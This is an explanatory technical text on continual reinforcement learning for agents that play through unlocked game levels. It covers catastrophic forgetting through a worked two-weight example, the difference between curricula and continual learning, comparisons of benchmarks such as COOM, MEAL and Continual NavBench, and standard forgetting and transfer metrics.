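# Continual reinforcement learning on tasks unlocked one after another: forgetting, curricula and adaptation to new obstacles

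## Why learning a new level can erase an old one

Continual reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error while their tasks keep changing. In a video game with locked levels, for example, an agent practises level 1 until it can clear it, which unlocks level 2. The agent then practises level 2 instead, and so on through the game. While learning the later levels, it can lose its ability to clear the earlier ones. It can also become worse at learning anything new. The first failure is easy to produce, even in a model with only two adjustable numbers.

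### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment (where the character stands, what is on the screen), picks an action (jump, go forward), and receives the next state and a number called the reward. It isn't told which action was correct, so it has to find out by trying, and the reward for a good move may arrive long after the move.

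The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, write the return from time t as

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where R is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function predicts this quantity. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from there. The value of an action in a state is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate action values can simply take the action with the highest one.

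A game has too many possible screens to store a value for each in a table, so the agent computes its values or its policy with a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Each training update changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on a few recent examples. This also changes the output for other screens, which is why the agent can generalise to new screens but also forget old levels.

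On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has just gathered. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual example, collects a batch of play, makes a few passes over it while limiting how much the policy changes, and then discards the batch. Off-policy methods can also learn from data that an older policy produced, which they typically keep in a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn action values this way, and the original version sampled from the buffer uniformly at random (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020, *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*). Soft actor-critic (SAC) also trains from a buffer, but it learns a separate policy alongside the values and adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

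This difference matters once the level changes. A PPO agent that has moved on to level 2 soon has no level 1 data left to train on, while a DQN agent still has some until new experience pushes it out of the buffer. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) discusses a commercial example of how fast on-policy data ages. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, uses an on-policy method to learn from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Every update makes the earlier user data stale for computing the next one, so its developers release a new model and collect fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

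### Tasks in sequence

Khetarpal and colleagues define a task as a stationary decision process, meaning that its states, actions, rewards and rules for moving between states stay fixed. A single game level fits this definition well. A task sequence is the ordered list of tasks or levels that the agent meets during training, and a task boundary is the switch from one to the next, whether or not the agent is told. Each level may be stationary while the game as a whole is nonstationary, meaning that its rules, rewards or observations change while the agent is learning.

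Most experiments use a finite list of fixed tasks with clear breaks between them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) treats this setup as an experimental convenience, since an agent working in the world isn't told when its task has changed. The paper also points out that in reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised learning, where the learner is given labelled examples, the current policy determines which states the agent visits and therefore what it can learn from next. For example, an agent that no longer reaches the last room of a level gets no new data about that room.

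Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning new things. An agent can lose plasticity without forgetting (it may remember level 1 perfectly but be unable to learn level 9), and it can also have both problems. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines stability, the counterpart to plasticity, as maintaining performance on old tasks while learning new ones.

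Stability and plasticity conflict because both act on the same weights. Either is easy to get alone. For example, an agent that stops updating after level 1 will never forget it, but can't learn level 2. Training a separate network for every level, or storing and replaying everything the agent has seen, can provide both. Meinert and colleagues object that this only moves the difficulty into storage, network size or computation, all of which then grow with the number of tasks. Pan and colleagues therefore add scalability as a third demand. Separate networks may be sensible for a game with five levels but probably not for one with five thousand, and they also prevent the agent from using what it learned on one level to help with another.

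### A game with two levels and two weights

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to walk through doorways. It estimates the value of "go forward" as w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 is 1 when there is a doorway ahead and x2 is 1 when the floor beyond it is solid. Standing still is worth 0, so the agent goes forward whenever its estimate is positive.

In level 1, every doorway has a solid floor behind it, the features are (1, 1), and the correct value is 1. In level 2, the doorways open onto a pit, the features are (1, 0), and the correct value is −1.

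Training uses the standard update rule for a linear model, which changes each weight by the step size times the error (correct value minus estimate) times that weight's feature. With a step size of 0.5 and both weights starting at zero, a single update on level 1 produces w = (0.5, 0.5). The estimate for level 1 is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The agent has mastered level 1, and the game unlocks level 2.

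In level 2 the same weights give an estimate of 0.5, where the correct value is −1. The error is −1.5, so w1 changes by 0.5 × (−1.5) × 1 = −0.75 and lands on −0.25. The other weight stays where it was, because x2 is 0 throughout level 2. The estimate for level 2 has improved from 0.5 to −0.25. But level 1 depends on w1 as well, and its estimate is now −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25. Further training on level 2 alone continues the slide:

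| Updates on level 2 | w1 | w2 | Estimate in level 2 (correct: −1) | Estimate in level 1 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.625 | 0.5 | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| 3 | −0.8125 | 0.5 | −0.8125 | −0.3125 |
| In the limit | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first update cuts the estimate by three quarters, but it is still positive, so the agent still walks through the door in level 1 and the forgetting is not yet visible. After the second update, the agent stops at the door. It had mastered this move, and nothing that happened in level 1 counted against it.

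Two weights are enough for both levels, since (−1, 2) gives −1 + 2 = 1 in level 1 and −1 in level 2, as required. With these weights, a doorway is bad in itself, but a solid floor more than makes up for it. The agent forgets level 1 because of the order of training, not a lack of capacity. Training on level 2 alone could never lead the agent to this setting, because any weights with w1 = −1 are perfect for level 2 and its data provide no information about w2.

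Mixing the levels does lead to weights that solve both. If training starts again from (0.5, 0.5) and alternates one update on level 2 with one on level 1, each round removes a quarter of the remaining level 2 error and leaves level 1 exactly right. After ten rounds the weights are about (−0.92, 1.92) and still approaching (−1, 2). Joint training means training on all tasks together, while sequential fine-tuning means training on each in turn with nothing to protect the old ones. They usually serve as the upper and lower baselines for more sophisticated methods.

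An update on level 2 changes the estimate for level 1 by the step size times the error times the overlap between the two levels' features, which here is 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If the levels had shared no features, the overlap would have been zero and training on level 2 would have left the estimate for level 1 unchanged. But learning level 1 would not have helped with level 2 either. In the example, learning level 1 moved the estimate for level 2 from 0 to 0.5 before the agent had seen a pit. That would have been a head start if going forward had also been correct in level 2. Because going forward was wrong there, the agent began 1.5 away from the correct value instead of 1. This effect of earlier tasks on learning a new one is called forward transfer, and it can help or hurt.

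### The same mechanism in larger networks

Real networks have many more weights and compute their own features, but the account still applies fairly well. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, describes learning as movement through the space of possible weight settings. Training on one set of patterns brings the network to a point that solves them. Training on a second set moves it to a point that solves the second set, and nothing in the procedure requires the new point to solve the first set too. Researchers were surprised that even a short move could ruin earlier learning.

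French attributed the forgetting to overlap between the patterns of activity inside the network. Making these patterns sparser, so that each input switched on only a few units, reduced forgetting significantly as long as there were not too many patterns to learn, but it also made the network generalise less well to new examples. This is the same trade-off as in the doorway game, although here nobody had written the features by hand.

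Forgetting may also be shallower than a test score suggests. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost, and often found that it needed very little retraining. The doorway agent also relearns quickly. From its final weights of (−1, 0.5), one update on level 1 restores that level's estimate to 1. The same update raises the estimate for level 2 from −1 to −0.25, which is less accurate but still negative, so the agent acts correctly in both levels. Later work found forgetting that was not shallow at all, so it would be rash to count on this in general.

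In experiments that French describes, rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They readjusted to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to 8, as if they had lost what they first learned. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them quickly. French reasonably interprets the first result as possible catastrophic forgetting in an animal, but it comes from one kind of task, and he leaves the wider question open.

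### Early history and a definition

McCloskey and Cohen published the classic demonstration of the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a 1, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 sums that involve a 2. By French's account, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the second, and to 1% after five more. By 15 trials the network could not answer any of the old sums. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list gradually, so the result made such networks look less like human memory. Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990. The idea of continual learning as a goal for reinforcement learning developed separately, with more emphasis on accumulating skills than on losing them. In his doctoral dissertation, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement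 Environments*, Ring (1994) described it as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind", and built an agent that learned new skills on top of the ones it already had. In *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*, Ring (2005) observed that most reinforcement learning research still assumed an unchanging world. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gave a general mathematical definition, under which a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning.

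Abel and colleagues make "never stop learning" precise by treating an agent as searching through a set of fixed strategies, such as all the possible weight settings of a given network. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like one member of that set forever. Their first example is a collection of small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At every step, the current world switches to another with probability 0.001, and the agent's observations do not reveal which one is active. In a test with ten worlds, a learner with a constant step size earned more reward on average than one whose step size shrank to zero. This result is unsurprising, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. No fixed strategy of the kind they allow is best in every world, so an agent that settles on one must do badly after some of the switches.

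Forgetting is not part of this definition. Under it, the doorway game is not a continual problem, because the weights (−1, 2) act correctly in both levels and the best agent could adopt them and stop learning. Yet the agent trained on one level after the other still forgot. Behdin and colleagues distinguish continual problems, whose environments reward endless adaptation, from catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, which are difficulties of the neural networks people use to solve them. Likewise, if a game has a fixed list of levels and the network is large enough for all of them, one fixed policy would be enough, but it is hard to learn that policy one level at a time.

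Much of the experimental literature uses "continual" more loosely than Abel and colleagues do. Pan and colleagues describe the usual setting, in which tasks arrive in sequence and researchers judge the agent on all the tasks so far, not only the latest. Levels unlocked one after another fit this setting.

### Curriculum or continual learning?

Training on easy levels before hard ones follows a curriculum, which is a rule for choosing which tasks or levels the agent trains on and when. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate this with Quick Chess, a teaching game for children. The first subgame has only pawns on a five-by-five board, the next adds the king, and later ones add more pieces and enlarge the board until the child is playing full chess.

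In a curriculum, forgetting matters only if it removes something the final task needs. Narvekar and colleagues define curriculum learning as ordering experience to improve performance or training speed on a set of final tasks, and they evaluate a curriculum by comparing an agent trained on it with one that learned the final task from scratch. *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (2019) covers the narrower case of a single final task, with intermediate tasks generated specially to serve it. If the final task is full chess, an agent that plays it well is rated no lower for having forgotten how to win the pawn game.

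In continual learning, neither the agent nor its trainer chooses the order of the tasks, the tasks may have little in common, and old tasks still matter, though how much is not fully settled. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent must always perform well on everything it has ever learned, and give the example of someone who played tennis when young and has not practised since. We do not usually call that person a failed learner. It may be enough to relearn an old task quickly. The trainer has to decide this for the case at hand, because an agent that keeps its full skill at level 1 needs a different design from one that can relearn the level in a minute.

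Unlocked levels combine the two settings. Their order resembles a curriculum, since game designers tend to put easier levels first and have later ones build on them. The trainer often also controls another part of a curriculum, the promotion rule, which determines when the agent moves to a harder level. But the trainer usually cannot start with level 7 or reorder the levels, and the early levels are part of the game the agent has to play.

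The agent may even have to clear the earlier levels to reach the later ones. Suppose the game sends the agent back to level 1 after every defeat, and the agent clears each of the first five levels 90% of the time. It then reaches level 6 in about 59% of its attempts. If training on level 6 lowers its success rate on level 1 to 20%, it reaches level 6 in only about 13% of attempts, so forgetting level 1 removes most of the training data for level 6.

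The task boundary is also unusual in a game with locked levels, because the agent's own success opens the next level. In many experiments, the researcher instead moves the agent on after a fixed number of steps. Unlocking is a case of what Behdin and colleagues call action-induced nonstationarity, where the agent's behaviour changes the world it will face. A lucky run can open level 2 to an agent that has barely learned level 1, so two agents in the same game may meet the same pit at very different times and with very different amounts of practice.

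## Specifying the sequence of tasks and choosing a test environment

How much an agent forgets depends on the sequence of tasks as well as on the agent. The experimenter must decide what changes between levels, whether the agent is told when the level changes, whether it can return to earlier levels, whether the world resets after a failure, and how much storage and computation the agent may use. Most of these decisions are built into a test environment, so the same method can do well in one environment and fail in another.

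### What changes between levels

The mildest change between tasks is in appearance. The agent still has to shoot monsters, but the monsters have new bodies and the walls have new textures. A change of layout closes a door or moves a wall. A change of dynamics alters the results of the agent's actions, for example by making the character run more slowly. A change of reward may mean that an agent that used to hunt enemies now has to hide from them. The available actions can change too, often because a game uses one button for several jobs. Tomilin, Fang and colleagues built *COOM* (2023), a benchmark based on the shooter Doom, in which a single "execute" action fires a weapon in some levels and makes the character speed up or press a switch in others. They acknowledge that this may confuse an agent that is trying to remember how to play earlier levels.

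A change of reward can create a conflict that better memory will not resolve. In the doorway game of the previous section, the agent could tell the two levels apart by looking at the floor. If it can't see the floor, both levels produce the same single feature, x1 = 1, but the correct value is 1 in level 1 and −1 in level 2, so no value of w1 is correct for both. Alternating between the levels, which solved the original game, now swings w1 back and forth between about 1/3 and −1/3, and the agent is wrong about whichever level it did not practise last. Meinert and colleagues follow earlier work by Kessler and colleagues in distinguishing this from forgetting, since an agent may still have the skill and only be unable to tell when it applies.

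Old experience can also become false when the environment changes. Meinert and colleagues describe a test called LoCA, in which the reward changes in one part of an otherwise stable world. Wan and colleagues used it to test two agents that learn a predictive model of their environment. Both adapted poorly because their large replay buffers still held experience from before the change, but emptying the buffers made the models forget regions that the agents had not revisited. So storing old data is safe unless the game later changes an early level, for example by adding a trap to level 1.

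### Boundaries and labels

An agent can receive two kinds of hint about its place in the sequence. A boundary signal marks each change of level, which is a good time to store or protect what the agent has learned. A label identifies the current level, which helps the agent choose the right behaviour. A game with locked levels usually provides both, because the level number is on the screen.

A label makes it possible to remember two conflicting levels, but doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. Suppose the agent that can't see the floor gets a label as a second feature, which is 0 in level 1 and 1 in level 2. A weight of 1 on the doorway and −2 on the label would give the correct value in both levels, but training on the levels in sequence doesn't reach these weights. The weights (1, 0) are correct for level 1, and a single update on level 2 with a step size of 0.5 changes both by −1, to (0,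 −1). The estimate for level 2 is then correct, but the estimate for level 1 has fallen from 1 to 0, and the agent no longer walks through the door.

If each level has its own weight, and the label only selects which one to use, training on level 2 can't affect level 1. Researchers often do something similar by giving each task its own final layer, or output head, on top of a shared network. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperative cooking games, tested the label and the heads separately. Removing the label from the network's input made almost no difference, but replacing the separate heads with one shared head cut performance to about a third for all three methods tested.

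The COOM experiments gave similar results. On eight tasks with different goals, sequential fine-tuning scored 0.44 with separate heads and 0.13 with one head, even though the one-head agent still received the task label. A method that penalised any change to the old weights scored 0.73 with separate heads and 0.28 with one. Many published scores therefore depend on the assumptions that the agent always knows which level it is in and that the designer knew how many levels there would be. These assumptions are reasonable for a game with a fixed list of levels, but much less so for a warehouse robot.

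### Revisits, resets and the timing of the switch

When a task sequence returns to an old level, the agent rehearses that level, as it did with alternating updates in the doorway game. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), a platform with several benchmarks, sends the agent through its sequences of Atari and Procgen games five times. Some of the maze sequences in *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) also return to a maze the agent has seen before. A locked-level game that sends the player back to the start after every defeat already includes revisits. If the game saves progress, the trainer has to arrange them.

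Most games restart a level when the character dies. A restart puts the agent back in a known situation, so it can practise the same jump hundreds of times. Without resets, the agent has to continue from whatever situation its actions led to, even if it has eaten all the nearby food or fallen into a hole. Its experience is also one long stream in which consecutive moments are similar, so it can't easily mix old and new situations unless it has stored the old ones.

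COOM, MEAL and Kobanda's mazes all move the agent to the next task after a fixed amount of training. This makes methods easy to compare because every agent gets the same practice, but an agent that never learns to clear level 3 still gets the full amount of training on level 4.

### Memory, computation and tuning

On a COOM sequence of four tasks, most methods took 16 to 17 hours and about 35 GB of memory, while an agent that stored all its experience took about 25 hours and over 500 GB. That agent scored well (0.89 on both four-task sequences), but the researchers left it out of the eight-task experiments because they could not store its data. By default, COOM empties the replay buffer after every task, which makes forgetting much harder to avoid than it would be for an agent with enough disk space to keep its old data. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in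 Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add that storing old data can raise privacy problems in fields such as healthcare, though disk space is probably the greater concern for a game-playing agent.

Tuning is an easily overlooked resource. Researchers commonly run a method through the whole sequence several times with different settings and report the best result. Kobanda and colleagues, for example, tried five strengths for each penalty-based method and kept the best one for every maze sequence. Meinert and colleagues object that this practice leaks information about later tasks to the agent. It is possible in a simulated game, but not when an agent meets its levels only once.

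### COOM: new scenery or new goals

In COOM (Continual Doom), the agent sees a three-dimensional room in first person, with a 90-degree field of view. At each step the agent picks one of 12 combinations of moving, turning and the execute action. Each task lasts 200,000 steps, and after every 1,000 steps the researchers test the agent on all tasks in the sequence.

In one eight-task sequence, every task is a version of the Run and Gun scenario, in which the agent searches a maze for stationary enemies and shoots them. The goal stays the same, but the textures, the size and type of the enemies, the height of the agent's eyes, and obstacles such as pillars and torches vary. The other eight-task sequence changes the goal each time. The agent has to cross a corridor full of pits, deliver weapons to a platform, hide from monsters, stand on platforms in a lake of lava, attack enemies with a chainsaw,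 press switches to stop a descending ceiling, shoot enemies, and finally collect health kits. Some of these goals conflict, since an agent that has learned to run from monsters has to unlearn this in the chainsaw task.

Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent trained only on that task until it stopped improving. The table gives the average score and the forgetting, which is the average drop in score from the end of training on a task to the end of the sequence.

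| Method | Score, new scenery | Forgetting, new scenery | Score, new goals | Forgetting, new goals | Score, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| EWC | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| PackNet | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.92 | −0.03 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. PackNet freezes the most important weights after each task and leaves the rest for later tasks. ClonEx-SAC stores a sample of old experience and keeps training the policy to act as it used to in those situations. All three almost eliminate forgetting, but EWC scores lower because it learns new tasks slowly.

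Surprisingly, new scenery caused more forgetting than new goals. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that visual changes alone are hard enough to test continual learning methods. Fine-tuning lost 0.84 on the hiding task and nothing on the lava task, so the average covers very different cases and does not establish that new goals are easier to remember. The researchers also used a single order for each sequence. Tasks near the start are overwritten more than tasks near the end, and separating this effect from task difficulty would require shuffling the tasks.

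The hard version keeps the changing goals but makes each task more difficult. For example, only one weapon lies on the ground at a time instead of five, and the switches that raise the ceiling have the same texture as the wall. No method did well. Fine-tuning's forgetting fell to 0.10 because the agent had learned almost nothing it could forget.

### MEAL: a hundred kitchens

MEAL uses Overcooked, a game in which two or more cooks share a small kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. A program generates a new kitchen for each task and discards any in which the cooks could not complete a soup, so the supply of kitchens is practically endless. Level 1 kitchens are six or seven squares across with about 15% obstacles, and a cook can often manage alone. Level 2 kitchens are eight or nine squares across with about 25% obstacles, and narrow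 passages force the cooks to avoid blocking each other. Level 3 kitchens are ten or eleven squares across with about 35% obstacles. Walls often divide them into separate areas, so that no cook can make a soup alone and the cooks have to pass ingredients over the counters.

The environment is very fast because it runs on the same graphics processor as the learning algorithm. A task of 100 million steps takes about two minutes on an Nvidia H100, so a hundred tasks take a little over three hours. Most earlier benchmarks had only 5 to 15 tasks.

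Tomilin and colleagues score the cooks by how many soups they deliver, scaled so that 1 is the best a single cook could do. PackNet scored 1.75, 1.38 and 1.29 on the three levels, and EWC scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.62. Sequential fine-tuning scored 0.05 or less on every level. An online version of EWC, which lets the importance of old tasks fade, scored 1.61, 1.34 and 1.13. Only PackNet beat it on the two harder levels.

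The most useful result is that a short task sequence can hide large differences between methods. After 10 level 1 kitchens, EWC and its online version scored about the same (1.60 and 1.55). After 100 kitchens, the online version still scored 1.45, but ordinary EWC had fallen to 0.23 because its penalties had accumulated until the network could hardly change. Tomilin and colleagues reasonably ask how many published rankings would hold over a longer sequence.

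MEAL also mixes forgetting with the difficulty of teamwork. In level 2 kitchens, increasing the team from two cooks to four raised the forgetting score of online EWC from 0.06 to 0.82. Someone whose game has a single character can avoid this by running MEAL with one cook, but the levels would still all have the same goal, and each would still have a label and a separate head.

### Continual NavBench: learning from recordings

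Continual NavBench, a benchmark by Kobanda and colleagues, who work partly at the game company Ubisoft, addresses a studio's problem of keeping a bot's navigation up to date as designers alter the map. The agent learns from about 2,800 recorded runs, which amount to 10 hours of human play in 16 mazes, and never explores. Eight mazes are simple and 20 metres across. The other eight are 60 metres across and differ in which doors are open and whether the player can jump over the blocks.

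Learning from fixed recordings avoids the loop described in the previous section, in which an agent that forgets how to reach a room stops getting data about it. The data for each maze stays the same whatever the agent does, so any forgetting comes from training alone. For the same reason, good results here don't guarantee that a method will work in a game the agent has to explore for itself. The baseline agents learn by imitating the human players, not by trial and error.

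The agent goes through four mazes in each sequence, and the score is the percentage of successful runs across all four at the end. Three of the six sequences show how much depends on the choice of mazes:

| Training | Four large mazes, high then low blocks | Two large mazes that differ by one door | Small mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last maze only | 32.4 | 46.8 | 90.6 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 35.3 | 56.3 | 94.1 |
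| EWC | 39.6 | 56.5 | 94.8 |
| Replay of all recordings | 75.5 | 61.2 | 97.8 |
| Progressive networks | 94.4 | 85.0 | 98.8 |

In the small mazes, an agent trained only on the last one still succeeds in 90.6% of runs. The mazes are so alike that there is little to forget, so this sequence barely distinguishes a good method from no method. The sequence with high and low blocks is far more demanding. Fine-tuning through all four mazes is hardly better than training only on the last one.

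The middle column is harder to explain. The agent trains in one maze, then twice in a row in a second, then in the first again. The mazes differ only in whether one door is open, yet replaying the recordings from both gives only 61.2%, compared with 77.2% for training a separate agent on each task. The likely reason is the same conflict that trapped the doorway agent when it couldn't see the floor. The maze agent receives its position, its goal and the distance to nearby obstacles. From most places it can't tell whether a distant door is open, although the best route depends on it. Storing more data doesn't help. Progressive networks avoid the conflict by keeping the tasks separate, adding new layers for each task and freezing the old ones, but they grow faster than any other method tested.

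### Other environments

Continual World, a sequence of tasks for a simulated robot arm, is one of the most widely used benchmarks. CORA includes sequences from Atari, Procgen, MiniHack and CHORES. Its six Atari games have little in common, so they are a good test of forgetting but a poor test of transfer. In the Procgen sequence, the agent trains on 200 generated levels of each game, and CORA then tests it on unseen levels. The 15 MiniHack tasks all use the same graphics, so the agent can't easily tell them apart by sight, and CORA tests it on harder versions than it trained on. The CHORES sequences put the agent in realistic homes and show it a picture of the goal.

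*L2Explorer* (Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) builds three-dimensional worlds from text files. Each file specifies the world's size, lighting, objects and their rewards, as well as the agent's speed, and the program can use a new file at every reset. The trainer can therefore make two levels slightly or very different, and move between them suddenly or gradually. Johnson and colleagues warn that levels that look similar to a person may not be similar for a learning algorithm.

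Forager and AgarCL have no sequence of levels. Forager is a small grid world where the agent gathers objects, sees only its surroundings, and isn't told when the rewards change. AgarCL is a richer visual game with opponents. When the agent dies, it respawns and the game continues.

| Environment | What changes | Number of tasks | Boundaries given? | Cost to run | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
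| Continual World | Robot-arm task | 10, or the same 10 twice | Yes | Moderate; simulation runs on the CPU | Forgetting and transfer in motor control | Learning from images |
| CORA | Game, level, room or object | 6 Atari, 6 Procgen, 15 MiniHack, plus CHORES | Available, but not every method uses them | Days for Procgen, weeks for Atari | Performance on unseen levels | All its properties in one agent |
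| COOM | Scenery or goal | 4, 8 or 16 | Yes | 16–17 hours for 4 tasks | Effect of new scenery and of new goals | Effect of order; gradual change |
| Continual NavBench | Doors and blocks | 4 per sequence, from 16 mazes | Yes | Low; 4 CPU cores for most methods | Forgetting with the data held fixed | Exploration |
| MEAL | Kitchen layout or partner | 100 or more | Yes | About 2 minutes per task on an H100 | Effects of long sequences | Changes of goal |
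| L2Explorer | Almost anything | Set by the user | Set by the user | Lower than driving simulators | Effect of similarity between levels | Ready comparison with published scores |
| Forager | Rewards and surroundings | One continuing world | No | Low; simulator memory stays constant | Learning without notice of change | Recall after long delays |
| AgarCL | Surroundings and opponents | One continuing game, plus mini-games | No | Higher than Forager | Whether an agent copes with many difficulties at once | Which difficulty caused a failure |

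### Ten properties and no agent that has them all

Most rows of this table leave something out, and Meinert and colleagues argue that the gaps matter. They list ten properties that they would like an agent to have over one continuing life:

1. It learns as it acts, with no task labels, no boundary signals and no resets.
2. It keeps useful skills and stays able to learn.
3. It works within fixed limits on storage, network size and computation.
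4. It spends little computation on simple problems and more on complex ones.
5. It controls what information it gathers.
6. It remembers for its whole life, and can connect an action with a result that comes much later.
7. It learns useful things before any reward depends on them.
8. It learns to predict the consequences of its actions, and revises these predictions.
9. It weighs delays, competing goals and rare dangers against each other.
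10. It builds plans from reusable parts and can pursue several at once.

Researchers have made progress on each of these ten properties, and an agent can already learn without labels or resets. Anand and Precup ran one in Jelly Bean World, a grid world that never restarted and where the rewards reversed from time to time without notice. But success in separate tests doesn't show that one agent can have all the properties at once. For example, learning a new kind of planning may damage memory that worked when tested separately. Meinert and colleagues reviewed 19 benchmarks and focused tests and found none that examines even the six behavioural properties (numbers 2 and 6 to 10) in a single agent without labels and resets. They know of no published agent that combines all ten.

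No agent meets all ten demanding conditions at once, which is not very surprising. The authors call their list opinionated and accept that an agent might learn continually without satisfying every item. They argue more convincingly that researchers who measure properties one at a time will not notice when those properties interfere. The authors propose a grid world in which eaten food never grows back, food colours change from region to region, and a salty bean relieves hunger now but causes thirst ten steps later. People can play it, but the authors have not yet run agents in it.

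The first property is stricter than necessary for a game with numbered levels and restarts, but fixed storage limits and the ability to keep learning still matter there.

### The case for simple sequences

An agent that does badly in AgarCL may have forgotten something, lost the ability to learn, or failed to remember what is off the screen, or it may be bad at the game. The overall score does not show which, as Meinert and colleagues acknowledge. In a simple sequence, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Three of the CHORES sequences do this, changing only the room, only the type of task or only the object. The collapse of EWC in MEAL is also convincing because the kitchens came from the same generator at the same difficulty and only their number differed.

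Simpler environments also run faster. Powers and colleagues had hoped to test everything in one environment, but found this impractical because realistic simulators were too slow for long sequences. However, simplification can hide the effect that matters, as testing on ten kitchens hid the weakness of EWC. It makes sense to find causes in simple sequences, then check that the result holds when the sequence is longer and the labels are removed.

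### Choosing an environment

Continual NavBench is a sensible first choice for quickly testing whether a method keeps old skills, provided the sequences include the large mazes. COOM is better if the agent learns from images, especially if later levels change the goal. MEAL is the better choice for sequences of dozens of levels, because results from ten tasks may not carry over to longer sequences. The Procgen and MiniHack parts of CORA suit tests on unseen levels. L2Explorer suits studies of how similar two levels must be before learning one helps with the other, if the trainer is willing to build the levels. For changes that come without notice, Forager is a good first test and AgarCL a harder second one. Continual World is mainly useful for robot control and for comparison with the many papers that have used it.

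None of the ready-made sequences unlocks a level when the agent clears the previous one. Anyone training an agent for a game that does will need to test in that game as well, preferably twice: once with levels opening on a fixed schedule and the agent starting directly in each, and once with levels unlocking as they do for players. If the agent learns level 6 well when it starts there but rarely clears it in the real game, the first thing to check is whether it can still get through levels 1 to 5.

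## Measuring what was learned, kept and lost

Researchers usually test an agent on every level after every stage of training, because a single test at the end can't show whether an agent that fails level 1 forgot it or never learned it. They then compute a few standard scores from the results. These scores are easy to calculate, but their definitions vary between papers, and they miss anything that happens between tests.

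### The evaluation procedure

1. Test the untrained agent on every level, since random play may already clear an easy one.
2. Train on level 1 until the stage ends, either after a fixed number of steps or when the agent satisfies the promotion rule.
3. Pause training and test the agent on every level, including those it has not unlocked. Keep the weights fixed during the tests and keep the test experience out of the replay buffer.
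4. Enter the success rates as a new row in a table.
5. Open the next level and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last stage is over.
6. Repeat the whole run with several random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the initial weights and the agent's random choices.
7. Compute the scores for each run, then average them over the runs.

Step 3 requires a way to start the agent directly in a locked level. Without one, the entries for future levels stay blank. Each test also needs enough attempts to distinguish agents with similar success rates. Powers and colleagues test the agent on 10 episodes of each task. If an agent's true success rate is 0.85, 10 attempts give a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to reliably distinguish it from an agent with a rate of 0.75. With 100 attempts, the standard error is about 0.04.

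Suppose a run on three levels produces these success rates:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After stage 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| After stage 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

### Final average, forgetting and backward transfer

Let R(i, j) be the success rate on level j after stage i, and let N be the number of levels. The final average uses only the last row:

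final average = [R(N, 1) + R(N, 2) + … + R(N, N)] / N

Here it is (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.57. Forgetting compares the last row with the diagonal, which holds the score on each level just after the agent trained on it:

forgetting of level j = R(j, j) − R(N, j)

The agent has lost 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 on level 1 and 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 on level 2, so mean forgetting is 0.425. The mean excludes level 3 because no training followed it. Backward transfer is forgetting with the opposite sign, R(N, j) − R(j, j), so its mean here is −0.425. A positive value would mean that training on later levels had improved the agent's play on earlier ones.

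Some papers use different formulas. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021) includes the last task in the average, and because forgetting on that task is always zero, the same table gives 0.28 instead of 0.425. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) measures forgetting from the best earlier score on a level, which may not be the score just after training. If an agent scored 0.70, 0.90 and 0.70 on level 1 after the three stages, its forgetting would be 0 measured from the score just after training and 0.20 measured from the best earlier score.

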